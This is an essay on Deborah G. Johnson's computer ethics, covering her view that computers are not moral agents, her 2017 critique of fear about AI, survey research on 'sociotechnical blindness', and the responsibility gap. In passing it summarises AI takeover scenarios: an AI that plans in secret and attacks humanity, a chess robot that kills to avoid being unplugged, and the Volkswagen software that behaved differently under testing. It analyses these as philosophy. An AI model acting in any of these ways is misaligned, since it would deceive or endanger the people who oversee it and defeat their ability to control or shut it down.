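# Deborah G. Johnson's computer ethics and her critique of fear about AI

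## Johnson's computer ethics and her case that computers are not moral agents

Deborah G. Johnson (born 1945) is an American philosopher who helped establish computer ethics, the study of the moral questions raised by the design and use of computers. She wrote the field's first major textbook and taught in the University of Virginia's engineering school from 2001 until she retired in 2016. She often wrote about the part machines play when people use them to do right or wrong. She argued, most fully in 2006, that computers matter morally but are not moral agents, which are beings that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it. In 2017, she and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio applied the same view to public fear of AI.

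### The field and its first textbook

Johnson did not found or name computer ethics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, the philosopher Terrell Bynum credits Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who helped develop electronic computers during the Second World War, with founding the field. In books published in 1948 and 1950, Wiener wrote about security, the jobs that automatic factories would destroy, and the duties of the people who build such machines. However, he did not see this as a new branch of ethics or give it a name.

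The name "computer ethics" came from Walter Maner, who was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia in 1976. Maner noticed that a case often became harder, or changed character, once a computer was involved. He considered calling the new subject "information ethics". As Bynum explains in *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics* (2015), Maner chose "computer ethics" because he was planning a course for computer science students.

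Johnson was Maner's colleague in the philosophy department, and she was drawn to the proposed field largely because she thought he was wrong about it. By the early 1980s she had moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where a grant paid for a set of teaching modules. She worked these into *Computer Ethics* (1985), which covered the ownership of software, privacy, the responsibilities of computer professionals and the fair distribution of technology and power. New editions followed in 1994, 2001 and 2009, the last with the computer scientist Keith Miller. In these editions Johnson added hacking, technology for people with disabilities and ethics on the internet.

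Johnson treated computer ethics as a study of people and society, and hardly any of these topics concerns the machine itself. She asked what people may own, what they may find out about one another, and what a profession owes the public.

### Old problems or new ones

Johnson's disagreement with Maner grew into what philosophers call the uniqueness debate. Maner held that computers create wholly new moral problems, and he used analogy as his test. People usually judge an unfamiliar problem by comparing it with a familiar one. Where no case from outside computing is close enough, Maner argued, they have to discover new values and formulate new principles. Johnson granted that computers give old problems "a new twist". In later editions of her textbook, she also granted that they had raised specific new questions, such as whether the law should protect the ownership of software. But she called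 these "new species of old moral issues" and denied that any of them required an addition to ethical theory.

Maner and Johnson differ over what software ownership shows. Older law had copyright for books and patents for machines, and a program resembles both without quite fitting either. People can read it like a text, it does work like a machine, and anyone can copy it for almost nothing while the owner keeps the original. On Maner's view, neither comparison settles whether copying a program is theft, and this failure is evidence that people need a principle that neither supplies. On Johnson's view, people who argue about software are asking old questions about whether someone who makes something deserves to control it, and how much that control may burden everyone else. Lawmakers have to work out how these questions apply to programs, but they don't need a new theory of property to do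 so.

Johnson has the better argument in that case. If an analogy fails, no earlier case settles the matter, but an earlier principle might still do so.

Databases are harder for Johnson to fit into an old moral category. Opening another person's letters violates privacy on any traditional account. But a company that gathers ten thousand facts about a person, each of which somebody could have learned legitimately, does nothing that the older norms clearly forbade, and yet the person may reasonably feel wronged. Johnson can reply that the value at stake is still privacy. That is true, but old categories can be widened to include almost any problem, and then her claim rules nothing out. In 1985 the philosopher James Moor avoided this dispute by arguing that computers let people do things nobody could do before, so often no rule exists about whether they should. He called this a "policy vacuum",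 which somebody has to fill whether or not the problem counts as new.

### The argument of 2006

By the early 2000s several writers were discussing "artificial moral agents". Brey (2014) describes the traditional moral agent as a being that knows right from wrong, chooses its actions freely and is responsible for them. In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson thought the debate had forced both sides to choose between two mistaken views: that computers are moral agents, or that they are neutral and morality concerns only the people who use them.

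Her argument begins with a distinction between artefacts and technology. An artefact is the physical object, while technology is the object together with the knowledge, relationships and social practices that produce it and give it a use. Johnson treats the object alone as the abstraction, though most people would call it concrete and the social side abstract. Nobody ever comes across a computer without makers, a setting and a purpose, so talking about "the computer" on its own means mentally removing these.

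She then borrows a test from action theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what separates doing something from merely undergoing it. Behaviour counts as action, and so is open to moral judgement, when it meets five conditions:

- The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
- Something happens outwardly, as when the agent moves.
- The mental states cause that outward event.
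- The event has an effect in the world.
- The effect falls on a moral patient, meaning a being that others can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that most of this is true of computers. Changes inside a computer cause outward events, and those events can hurt people, as when a computer sends a signal that stops a life-support machine. But she denies that the computer's internal states are mental. Even if we described them as mental, she says, none of them would be an intending to act.

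Johnson explains why the intending matters with an example of two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Both believe that she is about to do something terrible, want her to stop, and have a gun within reach, but only John fires. Since the men share the same beliefs and desires, these cannot explain the difference. Johnson attributes it to an intending that only John formed, which she traces to his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but she thinks that morality makes no sense without it.

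One objection is that some computers are unpredictable too. A neural network can learn to behave in ways that its programmers cannot follow, and perhaps that is a kind of freedom. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether unpredictability in a machine is like freedom in a person in the respect that matters. She may well be right, but this answer is too weak to support her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" autonomous moral agents, because that would require knowing that the two are different.

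The more original half of the paper argues that computers have a kind of intentionality. Philosophers use this word for the way a thought or a sentence is about something, and Johnson extends it to artefacts. Designers make a thing to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and it remains ready to do so after the designers have finished their work. The programmers of a search engine didn't foresee most of the queries people would type, but they did decide how the engine turns a query into results. A stick also responds when somebody swings it, but nobody designed it to, so computers are closer to moral agents than sticks are. When a person acts by means of a computer, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute, and Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

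Her main example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child who steps on it years later. Johnson does not treat the explosion like a rockfall, even though nobody else was there and nobody meant to kill that child. The designers made the mine to explode under enough weight from anyone, the soldiers chose the field, and those decisions explain the child's death.

Johnson then considers a more sophisticated artefact, a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one and learns which method works best. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson holds that this changes nothing important, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn, and people who release something they do not fully understand are engaging in risky behaviour.

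The landmine example does show that people belong in the explanation, but Johnson's own premises complicate the question of how much blame each of them carries. Her account of moral agency excuses people from consequences they could not foresee, and she describes the consequences of the worm program as partly unforeseeable. This might help excuse a careful designer whose well-tested system learned something harmful, though hardly one who set out to break into other people's computers. The careful designer's case is the sort behind the "responsibility gap" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

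Johnson was sometimes more willing to describe computers in terms of agency. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compared programs with stockbrokers and lawyers, who pursue a client's interests within the limits of a role. A client can sue a broker who fails to meet a certain standard of diligence, and they suggested developing similar standards for programs, perhaps before anyone puts the programs into operation. But the likeness is functional. In later work that Tollon surveys in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Johnson and other co-authors pointed out that a traffic light and a traffic officer do the same job but are not morally the same.

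### Agents without minds

Two years before Johnson's paper, Floridi and Sanders had made a strong case in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that an artificial system can be a moral agent whether or not it has a mind. They assess a system at a given "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to look at. A system is an agent at that level if it is interactive (it changes state in response to its surroundings), autonomous (it can also change state without any stimulus) and adaptive (it can change the rules by which it changes state, so that from outside it seems to learn). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil.

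In their test case, an observer watches two hospital carers, one human and the other software, through a security camera. Each monitors a patient, makes decisions and revises its procedures based on earlier results. One kills the patient and the other cures her. An observer who cannot tell which carer is human, they argue, has no good reason to call only one of them a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which belongs to whatever is the source of some good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentions and opens an agent to praise and blame. They give the example of a search-and-rescue dog that saves a life while playing what is, to the dog, a game. Nobody credits the dog with doing its duty, but it is still the source of the good. Software that does harm is likewise accountable but not to blame, and people can repair, disconnect or delete it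 without any question of guilt. This scheme is attractive in practice because a fault in a large program, built by a big team with bought-in components and maintained for years, may be impossible to trace to any individual.

Johnson answers that levels of abstraction that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it have no bearing on moral agency. She also thinks calling computers agents is "dangerous" because it encourages the belief that technology develops by a logic of its own. People who believe that will not try to steer technology or scrutinise how others have designed it.

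Floridi and Sanders agree with Johnson that software is not responsible for anything, and she agrees with them that it is not neutral. They disagree mostly about where to look after something has gone wrong. Johnson's warning is a prediction about where people will direct their attention, but she gives no example of engineers who escaped scrutiny because someone had called their program an agent. Identifying a system as the source of a harm might instead lead people to investigate its makers.

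Still, she identifies a real weakness in her opponents' position, as one of their own examples shows. MENACE is a device made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches a run of games sees its play improve, so at that level of observation it is adaptive and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see the beads finds a fixed rule for adding and removing them, so at that level it is neither adaptive nor an agent. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf based an objection on the difference between the user's view and the designer's. They argue that when a program runs on a table of rules it cannot modify, the designer's view reveals that it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does, even if it looks autonomous to users.

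### Robots and animals

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) argue against the suggestion, common among writers on robots, that people should treat robots somewhat like pets and livestock. They say the comparison is misleading because animals suffer and robots do not. They accept that the two are alike in other ways, which a summary from the University of Bergen lists: both seem "other" to people, people become attached to both and can train both, and both can help or do harm.

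Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to three matters. On moral status, they hold that talk of a robot's suffering is metaphor, so it cannot ground duties like those people owe to animals. On liability, some writers want robot owners to be treated like the owner of a horse, who may have to pay if it bolts through a market. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that somebody should pay, but think product liability already supplies the reason, because a robot is a manufactured object with some unpredictability in it, whereas a horse's owner has only trained a creature that nobody built. The third matter is the worry that cruelty to humanoid robots might make people crueller to each other. If it did, they say, lawmakers could restrict what people do to robots. They could also restrict the design so that robots look less human and show no signs of pain, which is not an option with a dog.

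The philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019), objects that the claim about suffering is more assertion than argument. He argues that nobody has direct access to another creature's feelings, so people go by behaviour, with animals and with each other. A robot that behaved in every way like a suffering animal would therefore deserve the same concern. Danaher also disputes that humans have complete knowledge of a robot's circuitry, since teams assemble robots from parts that others made and some of the software is opaque to everyone.

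His point about knowledge is sound, and it matters more for systems that learn, because someone who understands the circuits perfectly may still have little idea what a trained program will do. But the liability argument still holds, because product liability does not require the manufacturer to understand everything about the product. The point about behaviour is weaker. Crying is good evidence of pain in a dog but poor evidence in a doll, because somebody built the doll to cry. That is a reason to distrust the behaviour of machines designed to seem alive, but it does not prove that no robot could ever suffer, and Johnson and Verdicchio write as though that had been proved.

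### Freedom and the word "never"

The claim that computers can never be moral agents has a similar problem, which Tollon traces to the mysterious freedom in the story of John and Jack. Johnson's argument presupposes libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free choice and could not have it if earlier causes fixed everything they did. Many philosophers reject this view, so anyone who follows Johnson must settle one of the longest-running disputes in philosophy before deciding whether a computer is a moral agent.

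That is a fair reading of her text. Suppose she is wrong about freedom, and people act freely whenever they act for their own reasons and nobody forces them, even if prior causes fixed the outcome. John still differs from Jack, but the difference now lies somewhere in the workings of their brains, and freedom no longer excludes machines in advance. Powers (2013) takes roughly this view in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, deliberately departing from his earlier work with Johnson. He argues that human beings are entirely material, so there is no "undesignable soul" that a computer must lack. On his account, a computer would be a moral agent if its own internal states, such as a representation of where a person is and a goal concerning that person, were its reasons for acting and caused it to help or harm someone. It would not have to be conscious. Powers replies to sceptics who want proof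 that these states mean anything to the computer that no one can offer such proof about another human being.

The reply is too quick, because people have grounds for attributing reasons to one another that don't apply to computers. They share a kind of body and brain, and each knows from their own experience what it is to have reasons. Johnson partly makes this point when she remarks that humans and computers are embodied differently. Powers does show that she has not ruled out machine agency, which he himself places in the future.

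So Johnson should give up the claim that computers can never be moral agents. She could keep most of the rest of her view, because her demand to examine designer, artefact and user does not depend on that claim. Even though a soldier who shoots a prisoner acts for his own reasons, a court may still want to hear from the officer who armed him and gave the order. Similarly, a computer with its own reasons would still have designers who gave it its abilities and users who set it to work. Johnson would have to change her view of how responsibility is divided, since the computer might carry some of it.

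## The 2017 argument that fear of AI leaves people out of the picture

By 2017 Johnson was applying her rule that people should judge designer, artefact and user together to fears about AI. Famous people were warning that AI might escape human control, and she thought most of them had forgotten the designers and users. She and Verdicchio published two short papers on the subject that year. They wrote *Reframing AI Discourse* for AI researchers, whom they held partly responsible for what the public believes about AI. *AI Anxiety*, which appeared in an information science journal, is shorter and blunter. The papers share examples and whole sentences, and they make the same argument.

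### The warnings

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published two open letters. One asked AI researchers to work on making AI beneficial to society as well as more capable. The other opposed autonomous weapons. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also warned that AI could get out of control, with disastrous results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described how this might happen in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Johnson and Verdicchio's summary, an AI improves its own capacity to improve, plans in secret, and attacks humanity once it is too strong to need secrecy, by which time it sets its own goals and people have no say.

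Johnson and Verdicchio call this kind of fear "AI anxiety" and think much of it is alarmist. They trace it to the first modern computers, when a machine that could think seemed to threaten the idea that thinking makes humans special. They also worry that public misunderstanding will hold back AI research.

The two papers treat the letter on weapons inconsistently. *AI Anxiety* cites it as the source for the warnings by Gates, Musk and Hawking. *Reframing AI Discourse* praises it as much more sensible than fear of uncontrollable AI, because it is about weapons ending up in the wrong hands. So some of the public concern that the papers try to correct was already about people.

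### Programs and stock exchanges

Johnson and Verdicchio start by distinguishing two things that people call "AI". A computational artefact works by computation, and may be a program alone, a program with sensors (as in a thermostat), or a program with sensors and moving parts, which is a robot. An AI system is such an artefact together with the people who work with it, the institutions around it and the meaning that people give to what it does. They are applying Johnson's 2006 distinction between artefact and technology to AI.

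A trading program, for example, is an artefact, while a stock exchange where people use trading programs is an AI system. The program has no effect until somebody connects it to the exchange and other people treat its output as a bid for shares. Johnson and Verdicchio think Bostrom's scenario leaves this out. They compare the scenario to a global stock exchange where bots keep trading after everyone has lost interest in money and the shares no longer represent companies.

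They make the same point about money and war. A program for a new currency is useless until networks of people accept certain computer records as money. Officers decide when to launch a military drone and when to bring it home. Even if they let the program decide when the drone returns, somebody has to choose the conditions for launching it. Whether a drone strike counts as an act of war depends on how governments regard it.

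These examples conflate two ways in which AI depends on people. A sale of shares exists only because people agree that it does, so an exchange without people makes no sense. But a missile destroys a house whatever anyone thinks. For physical harm, Johnson and Verdicchio have to rely on the more ordinary fact that people build, power and repair the machines. Sufficiently capable machines might take over those jobs too, and the comparison with a stock exchange gives no reason to think they couldn't.

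### What makes a machine autonomous

Johnson and Verdicchio think the word "autonomous" causes much of the trouble, so in *Reframing AI Discourse* they build a definition from small examples. The simplest is a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. Nobody intervenes while it runs, but it would be odd to call it autonomous because its programmer fixed every step in advance, so autonomy requires more than a lack of human intervention.

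Next they imagine a software agent that buys shares in the best company on the market. Its programmers have written the criteria for "best" into the code, but the agent's choice also depends on data that arrive while it is running. When two companies tie, one version of the agent asks its user which one to buy. A more autonomous version breaks the tie without asking. Its programmers might have it take the first company in alphabetical order, take the oldest, or choose at random.

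Sensors and moving parts can add to this autonomy. If a device waters a garden at fixed times, its owner has to switch it off after heavy rain and give the plants extra water in a drought. With a soil moisture sensor, the device can do without the owner's help. If engineers also give it wheels and arms, it could go round all the gardens in the area, fetching water for any that are dry.

An artefact has computational autonomy to the extent that it determines its course of action while it runs, based on its surroundings and without human intervention. This definition doesn't require wishes, interests or free will. Johnson and Verdicchio also count a wider range of action as greater autonomy, which is slightly confusing, because a thermostat may run for years without help and still do only one thing. Treating range separately would have been clearer, since how much damage a machine can do depends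 heavily on its range.

### Unpredictable, but within limits

Autonomy makes machines harder to predict, partly because people stop watching a machine that needs no supervision. If the watering robot is missing from its owner's garden, the owner can guess that it is in someone else's garden but not which one.

Johnson and Verdicchio attribute unpredictability to human ignorance, which takes several forms. People may not know which function a program uses, or when the program applied it. An ordinary random number generator applies a mathematical function to the time on the computer's clock, so even its designer cannot predict the result without knowing the millisecond at which it started. Other generators use quantum physics, sending light through a half-mirror and recording which way each photon goes, which nobody can predict. Most often, people don't know the machine's surroundings. Someone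 who hasn't studied the market, for example, cannot tell which shares the trading agent will buy.

Engineers sometimes add randomness on purpose. Johnson and Verdicchio describe experiments in which Google trained robotic arms to open a door. On each attempt the system added a small random number to the settings that controlled the arm's position, and it kept the movements that worked best.

In nearly all these cases, the observer lacks a particular fact. They don't cover trained neural networks, whose behavior engineers may be unable to predict even after inspecting them in full.

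Johnson and Verdicchio argue that designers limit any machine, however unpredictable, by choosing what kinds of input it can receive and what it can do in response. Their example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner cannot predict its path across the floor but can be sure that it won't fly or climb the walls, because it lacks the parts. Someone who read its software and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could also be sure that it would never compute it.

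They think this still holds when a machine learns. They imagine a future Roomba that uses a camera to compare objects on the floor with stored pictures of things it has encountered. When its owner scolds it for sucking up a piece of Lego, it learns to avoid Lego. Its behaviour has changed, but only within what its program and body allow.

Johnson and Verdicchio's real example is a Twitter bot that Microsoft took offline because it had learned racial slurs from other users and begun to tweet them. They point out that only the content of the tweets was unpredictable. The bot did not learn to do anything new, such as using internet banking. They add that its designers might have prevented the slurs by testing for them or by watching the bot more closely at the start.

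They are right about the bot, but the example is not reassuring, because Microsoft built the bot to tweet and it did all its harm by tweeting. Limits on what a machine can do keep people safe only if everything it can still do is harmless. That is roughly true of a vacuum cleaner, but not of a program that can write anything to anyone.

### Three faults in AI anxiety

Johnson and Verdicchio call the first fault "sociotechnical blindness", the failure to see the people and decisions that make AI systems what they are. Before any futuristic AI can exist, people will have to decide which research to fund, what to put into the programs, which hardware to connect and where to use the results. Others will have to launch, monitor and maintain the machines. Anyone who leaves these people out may come to believe that AI develops by itself. Johnson and Verdicchio make this complaint about computer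 scientist Steve Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot that kills to avoid being unplugged, asking who put the knife in its hand.

It is fair to ask where the people are in a story in which a dangerous machine simply appears. The question is less fair to the 2015 letter on research priorities. The people who signed it wanted researchers to change what they work on, so they plainly believed that researchers' decisions shape AI. People usually warn others in the hope that someone will decide differently.

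Another fault is confusing computational autonomy with human autonomy, which is the capacity to decide, choose and act that makes people answerable to moral rules. Johnson and Verdicchio draw on Kant's contrast between things that follow the laws of nature, as a leaf does when it turns towards the sun, and people, who can act on an idea of what a law requires, as when they keep a promise. Johnson and Verdicchio say that non-experts who hear a machine called autonomous picture something with free will and interests of its own, which programming could never fully control. They find "autonomy" useful shorthand as a metaphor for what goes on in a computer, but they object that people, including some scholars, forget it is a metaphor.

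This is a claim about what the public thinks, and neither paper offers any evidence for it. The scenarios they analyse in detail come from specialists. People can also fear a machine without this confusion. A driver whose brakes have failed fears what the car will do without thinking that the car wants anything.

In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that futurists misunderstand how technology develops. Futurists jump to an endpoint, such as superintelligence, without thinking about the steps that lead there. Those steps would take huge technical leaps and many human decisions, so Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that "no future development is inevitable simply from the nature of computation". They accept that human decisions will become more distant from what the machines do as AI advances, but they maintain that people will still have made decisions along the way.

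That is surely true, but it shows less than they suggest. When thousands of drivers each decide to take the same road, they can cause a traffic jam that none of them chose. Similarly, a long series of human decisions could lead to an AI that nobody chose and that no single person could have prevented.

They also waver about how likely such machines are. In *Reframing AI Discourse* they write that the machines would need new forms of computation, whose possibility is "neither probable nor improbable, but simply unknown". Shortly afterwards they call the machines impossible with the computing available then and "for the foreseeable future". If the possibility is unknown, that is a reason to take some precautions.

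### "Follow the humans"

Although they criticize alarmists, Johnson and Verdicchio admit that nobody has entirely refuted computationalism, the view that human mental processes are computations, so a computer could in theory reproduce them. Johnson had been firmer in 2006, when she wrote that computers could never be autonomous moral agents. She and Verdicchio now reply that, whether or not computationalism is true, it will take a human decision to treat something in a computer as equivalent to human autonomy. This reply is weak because, if computationalism is true, a machine might have the same capacity as a person whether or not anyone decided to say so, just as whales were mammals before anyone classified them that way.

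Their other concession, which matters more in practice, is that poorly bounded AI can escape human control, a possibility they called "already quite real" for certain systems. People might still be able to turn the machines off, but the more they depend on them, the more they will lose by doing so. The benefits of automation may also tempt people to be negligent. And since people's interests differ, some are likely to develop AI that serves themselves and not others.

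Johnson and Verdicchio think fear is justified if people direct it at those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough. They say that for AI, the journalists' and detectives' adage "follow the money" should become "follow the humans".

Johnson and Verdicchio accept that AI could get out of control, which is what the people they criticise were warning about, so there is much less to disagree about. The rest of their argument is mostly advice to look at the people behind AI. This is good advice, because a court or a parliament can question the head of a company but cannot usefully question a program. But there is reason to worry about the machine as well as its makers, and someone who wants to know how it might escape control will have to study both.

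### Measuring "sociotechnical blindness"

The term soon came into use in psychology as well. In 2019, Wang and Wang published a questionnaire that measures AI anxiety along four dimensions, one of which they called sociotechnical blindness. The others are anxiety about learning to use AI, about losing one's job to it, and about humanlike machines. Other researchers have since translated the questionnaire into several languages.

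Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults and included four items on sociotechnical blindness. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI" from 1 to 5, and the average for the four items was 3.41. People who scored higher on these items also tended to report higher general anxiety about AI, with a correlation of 0.60. When Uğur and Dursun compared several possible predictors of that anxiety, sociotechnical blindness was the strongest, just ahead of "technoparanoia", which covers worries about surveillance, control and misuse.

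This result is not good evidence for Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that sociotechnical blindness feeds AI anxiety, because the sample item measures something close to the opposite of what they meant. Someone who agrees that people overlook the social consequences of AI has noticed those consequences and thinks that others haven't. Johnson and Verdicchio would presumably agree with the statement too. Uğur and Dursun define the dimension as a sense that people neglect AI's social risks, and they explain their result by saying that people who are more alert to these risks feel more uneasy. That is plausible, but it doesn't apply to people who fail to see the humans behind AI.

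The result is also less reliable than it looks. Uğur and Dursun adapted both the blindness items and the general anxiety items from Wang and Wang's work on AI anxiety, so it's not surprising that the answers are correlated. It's also puzzling that willingness to learn about AI rises with anxiety in the simple correlations (0.61) but predicts less anxiety in the combined analysis, even though they report very little overlap among the predictors.

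Other researchers who use Wang and Wang's questionnaire describe the dimension in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a review of studies of health workers, describes it as beliefs about people's lack of knowledge of AI applications. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as an inability to understand AI's inner workings. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes it as perceived sociotechnical risks. *Artificial Intelligence: Readiness, Attitudes, and AI-Related Anxiety Among Oncology Nurses* describes it as misconceptions about AI autonomy and malfunction, which is closer to Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint about autonomy. None of these descriptions mentions the people who build and run AI.

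Statistical checks cannot fix this. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports the same four dimensions in its respondents' answers. This means that people who agree with one item in a group tend to agree with the rest, but not that the group's name is accurate.

Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, in *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (2020), changed the name to "socio-technical illiteracy", which they considered more neutral and more descriptive. They surveyed 65 computer science students at an American college. Scores for socio-technical illiteracy rose with both attitudes that draw people to technology and attitudes that put them off it. They concluded that their results contradict Johnson and Verdicchio's view that explaining the true state of AI would calm people's fears.

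Their study could not show whether explaining AI makes people more or less afraid, because they questioned the students only once and did not explain AI to any of them. Besides, Johnson and Verdicchio mainly wanted to change what people fear. A better test would be to give one group an accurate account of how AI works and who controls it, and then ask them what they fear.

### Who gains from the fear

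Appedu and Qin (2025) stay much closer to the original idea in *Discourses of fear around AI and their implications*, although they don't use the term or cite Johnson and Verdicchio. They want scholars to move past stories about AI "monsters" and focus on the people and institutions responsible for technological change.

Johnson and Verdicchio think people drop out of view because of confusion, which clearer language might fix. Appedu and Qin think technology industry leaders benefit from the fear. They argue that people who see AI as a monster will turn to the few who seem to have the knowledge and money to control it, and will give less attention to the harm those few are already doing. Their example is Elon Musk, who warned against summoning an AI "demon" and later invested billions of dollars in building AI.

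Musk's behaviour fits this explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI is dangerous and that he should build it before somebody else does. Appedu and Qin's paper is theoretical, and they leave empirical research for later. But they show that concern for the people behind AI can lead to very different practical advice. Johnson and Verdicchio feared that public anxiety would impede AI research, while Appedu and Qin suggest that librarians consider refusing to adopt AI at all.

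## Whether people remain responsible when a learning machine causes harm

"Follow the humans" is useful advice only if it leads to someone who can fairly be held responsible. Some philosophers think that machines that keep learning after release will sometimes cause harm for which no such person exists, which they call a responsibility gap. Johnson answered them in 2014, and again with Verdicchio in 2017 and 2018.

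### What makes a person responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it, she must have been able to know what her action might lead to, and she must have acted freely. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading her phone meets all three. If her brakes fail without warning a week after a garage checked them, she could not have known they would, and if a robber is holding a gun to her head, she is not acting freely.

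Computers can weaken each condition. Judges in several American states have used a program's risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how it calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret. In some public offices, the officials who meet citizens have little power to change the software's decisions.

### Matthias's robot dog

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that responsibility depends on control. He argues that a manufacturer passes control of a machine to the user through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a NASA technician loses a Mars vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take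 20 minutes to arrive. People put such a loss down to bad luck and share the cost.

A learning machine does not fit this arrangement because it changes its own rules during use, so no manual can describe exactly what it will do. In one example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999, that adjusts its walk to perform better. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The parents had only switched the toy on, and Sony's engineers had not taught it to gallop.

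Matthias gives good reasons why harm caused by a learning machine need not mean that its engineers did a poor job. Many of these machines use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which cannot happen without errors. The lifts in a ninety-storey tower, for example, have to keep adjusting to where people want to go, such as when a week-long conference fills the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible overall, but still be unable to promise that nobody will be stranded for half an hour. Engineers also cannot find out what a neural network has learned by reading it, because its knowledge is spread across a large table of numbers. They can only test it, and the results go out of date if it keeps learning.

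Human supervision isn't always possible. Matthias describes a program meant to detect lung cancer in biopsies where no experienced pathologist is available. A clinic with an expert to check every diagnosis would not need the program. He thinks people will not give up such machines and so must either blame someone unjustly or admit that nobody is to blame.

In a footnote, however, he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it weakens his case considerably, because somebody controls whether to sell the lift and what to tell buyers, even if nobody controls each thing it does.

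### Two decisions

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replied to Matthias and to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Sparrow argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the weapon itself could justly be held responsible for what the weapon did, and that it would therefore be wrong to use such weapons.

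Johnson argues that a responsibility gap would take two decisions. People would have to build, release and accept machines that nobody understands or controls, and they would also have to accept an arrangement in which nobody answers for what the machines do. She does not predict that people will refuse to build such machines, but even if they accept the machines, they could still reject that arrangement.

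Johnson thinks that even building the machines is not inevitable. She cites a 2012 US Department of Defense report, which suggested that the military would focus less on making robots autonomous and more on having them support human decisions. She accuses both Matthias and Sparrow of thinking that technology follows a logic of its own. This is fair to Matthias, who says that giving up learning machines is not realistic, but not to Sparrow, who argues that armies should not use autonomous weapons and so must think they have a choice.

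Johnson borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable to a forum if it has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An engineer's forum might be a court, a client or the public. What the forum may expect depends on custom, contracts and law, and is not determined by a machine's complexity. People in the future might expect robots to explain themselves, hold manufacturers accountable, or divide accountability among everyone who contributed. They might also accept that no human is responsible. Johnson thinks there are good reasons not to accept this, chiefly that developers who expect to answer for their machines will try harder to make them safe. She also worries that talk of a responsibility gap will make people comfortable with having one.

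Johnson shows that people can choose to hold someone accountable. But Matthias's complaint was that this would sometimes be unjust, and choosing to do it does not make it just. The better answer to Matthias is that the manufacturer of a learning machine chose to sell it, profits from it and can know in advance that it will make mistakes. So it is not unjust to ask the company to explain itself and pay for the damage, even if none of its employees did anything wrong. The law already does something similar under strict liability, which can make a company pay for harm it could not control.

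### What the designers should have known

In 2017, Johnson and Verdicchio answered the AIBO example. They say the designers who gave the robot the goal of saving its battery and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. More generally, releasing a robot that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who do it are responsible for the consequences.

This argument works for AIBO. Its designers only needed to foresee the obvious risk that a toy moving around a family's flat might run into a child, not that the robot would learn to gallop.

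Other accidents are harder to foresee. Suppose the robot learns that its battery lasts longer in the warm, starts resting against a gas heater and blocks the vent, and carbon monoxide poisons the family. Saying afterwards that the designers should have programmed it to keep away from heaters would not show that they were careless, because somebody could say something similar after any accident. Johnson and Verdicchio would need a standard for how much a reasonable designer should imagine and test, and they do not offer one.

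Any such standard would also change with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment and lost control of it when it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but so few people had experience with worms then that it was less clear whether he had been negligent. Similarly, if a robot dog poisoned a family, it might be bad luck the first time, but someone would be to blame if it happened to another family.

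### The Volkswagen fraud

In 2018, Johnson and Verdicchio discussed the Volkswagen emissions case. The US Environmental Protection Agency had discovered in 2015 that Volkswagen was selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software switched on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and switched it off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

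Johnson and Verdicchio use the Volkswagen case to distinguish two kinds of agency. Anything that affects what happens, including an alarm clock, has causal agency. Only beings whose intentions start the chain of events have intentional agency. The Volkswagen software had only causal agency, while the managers and engineers had both kinds.

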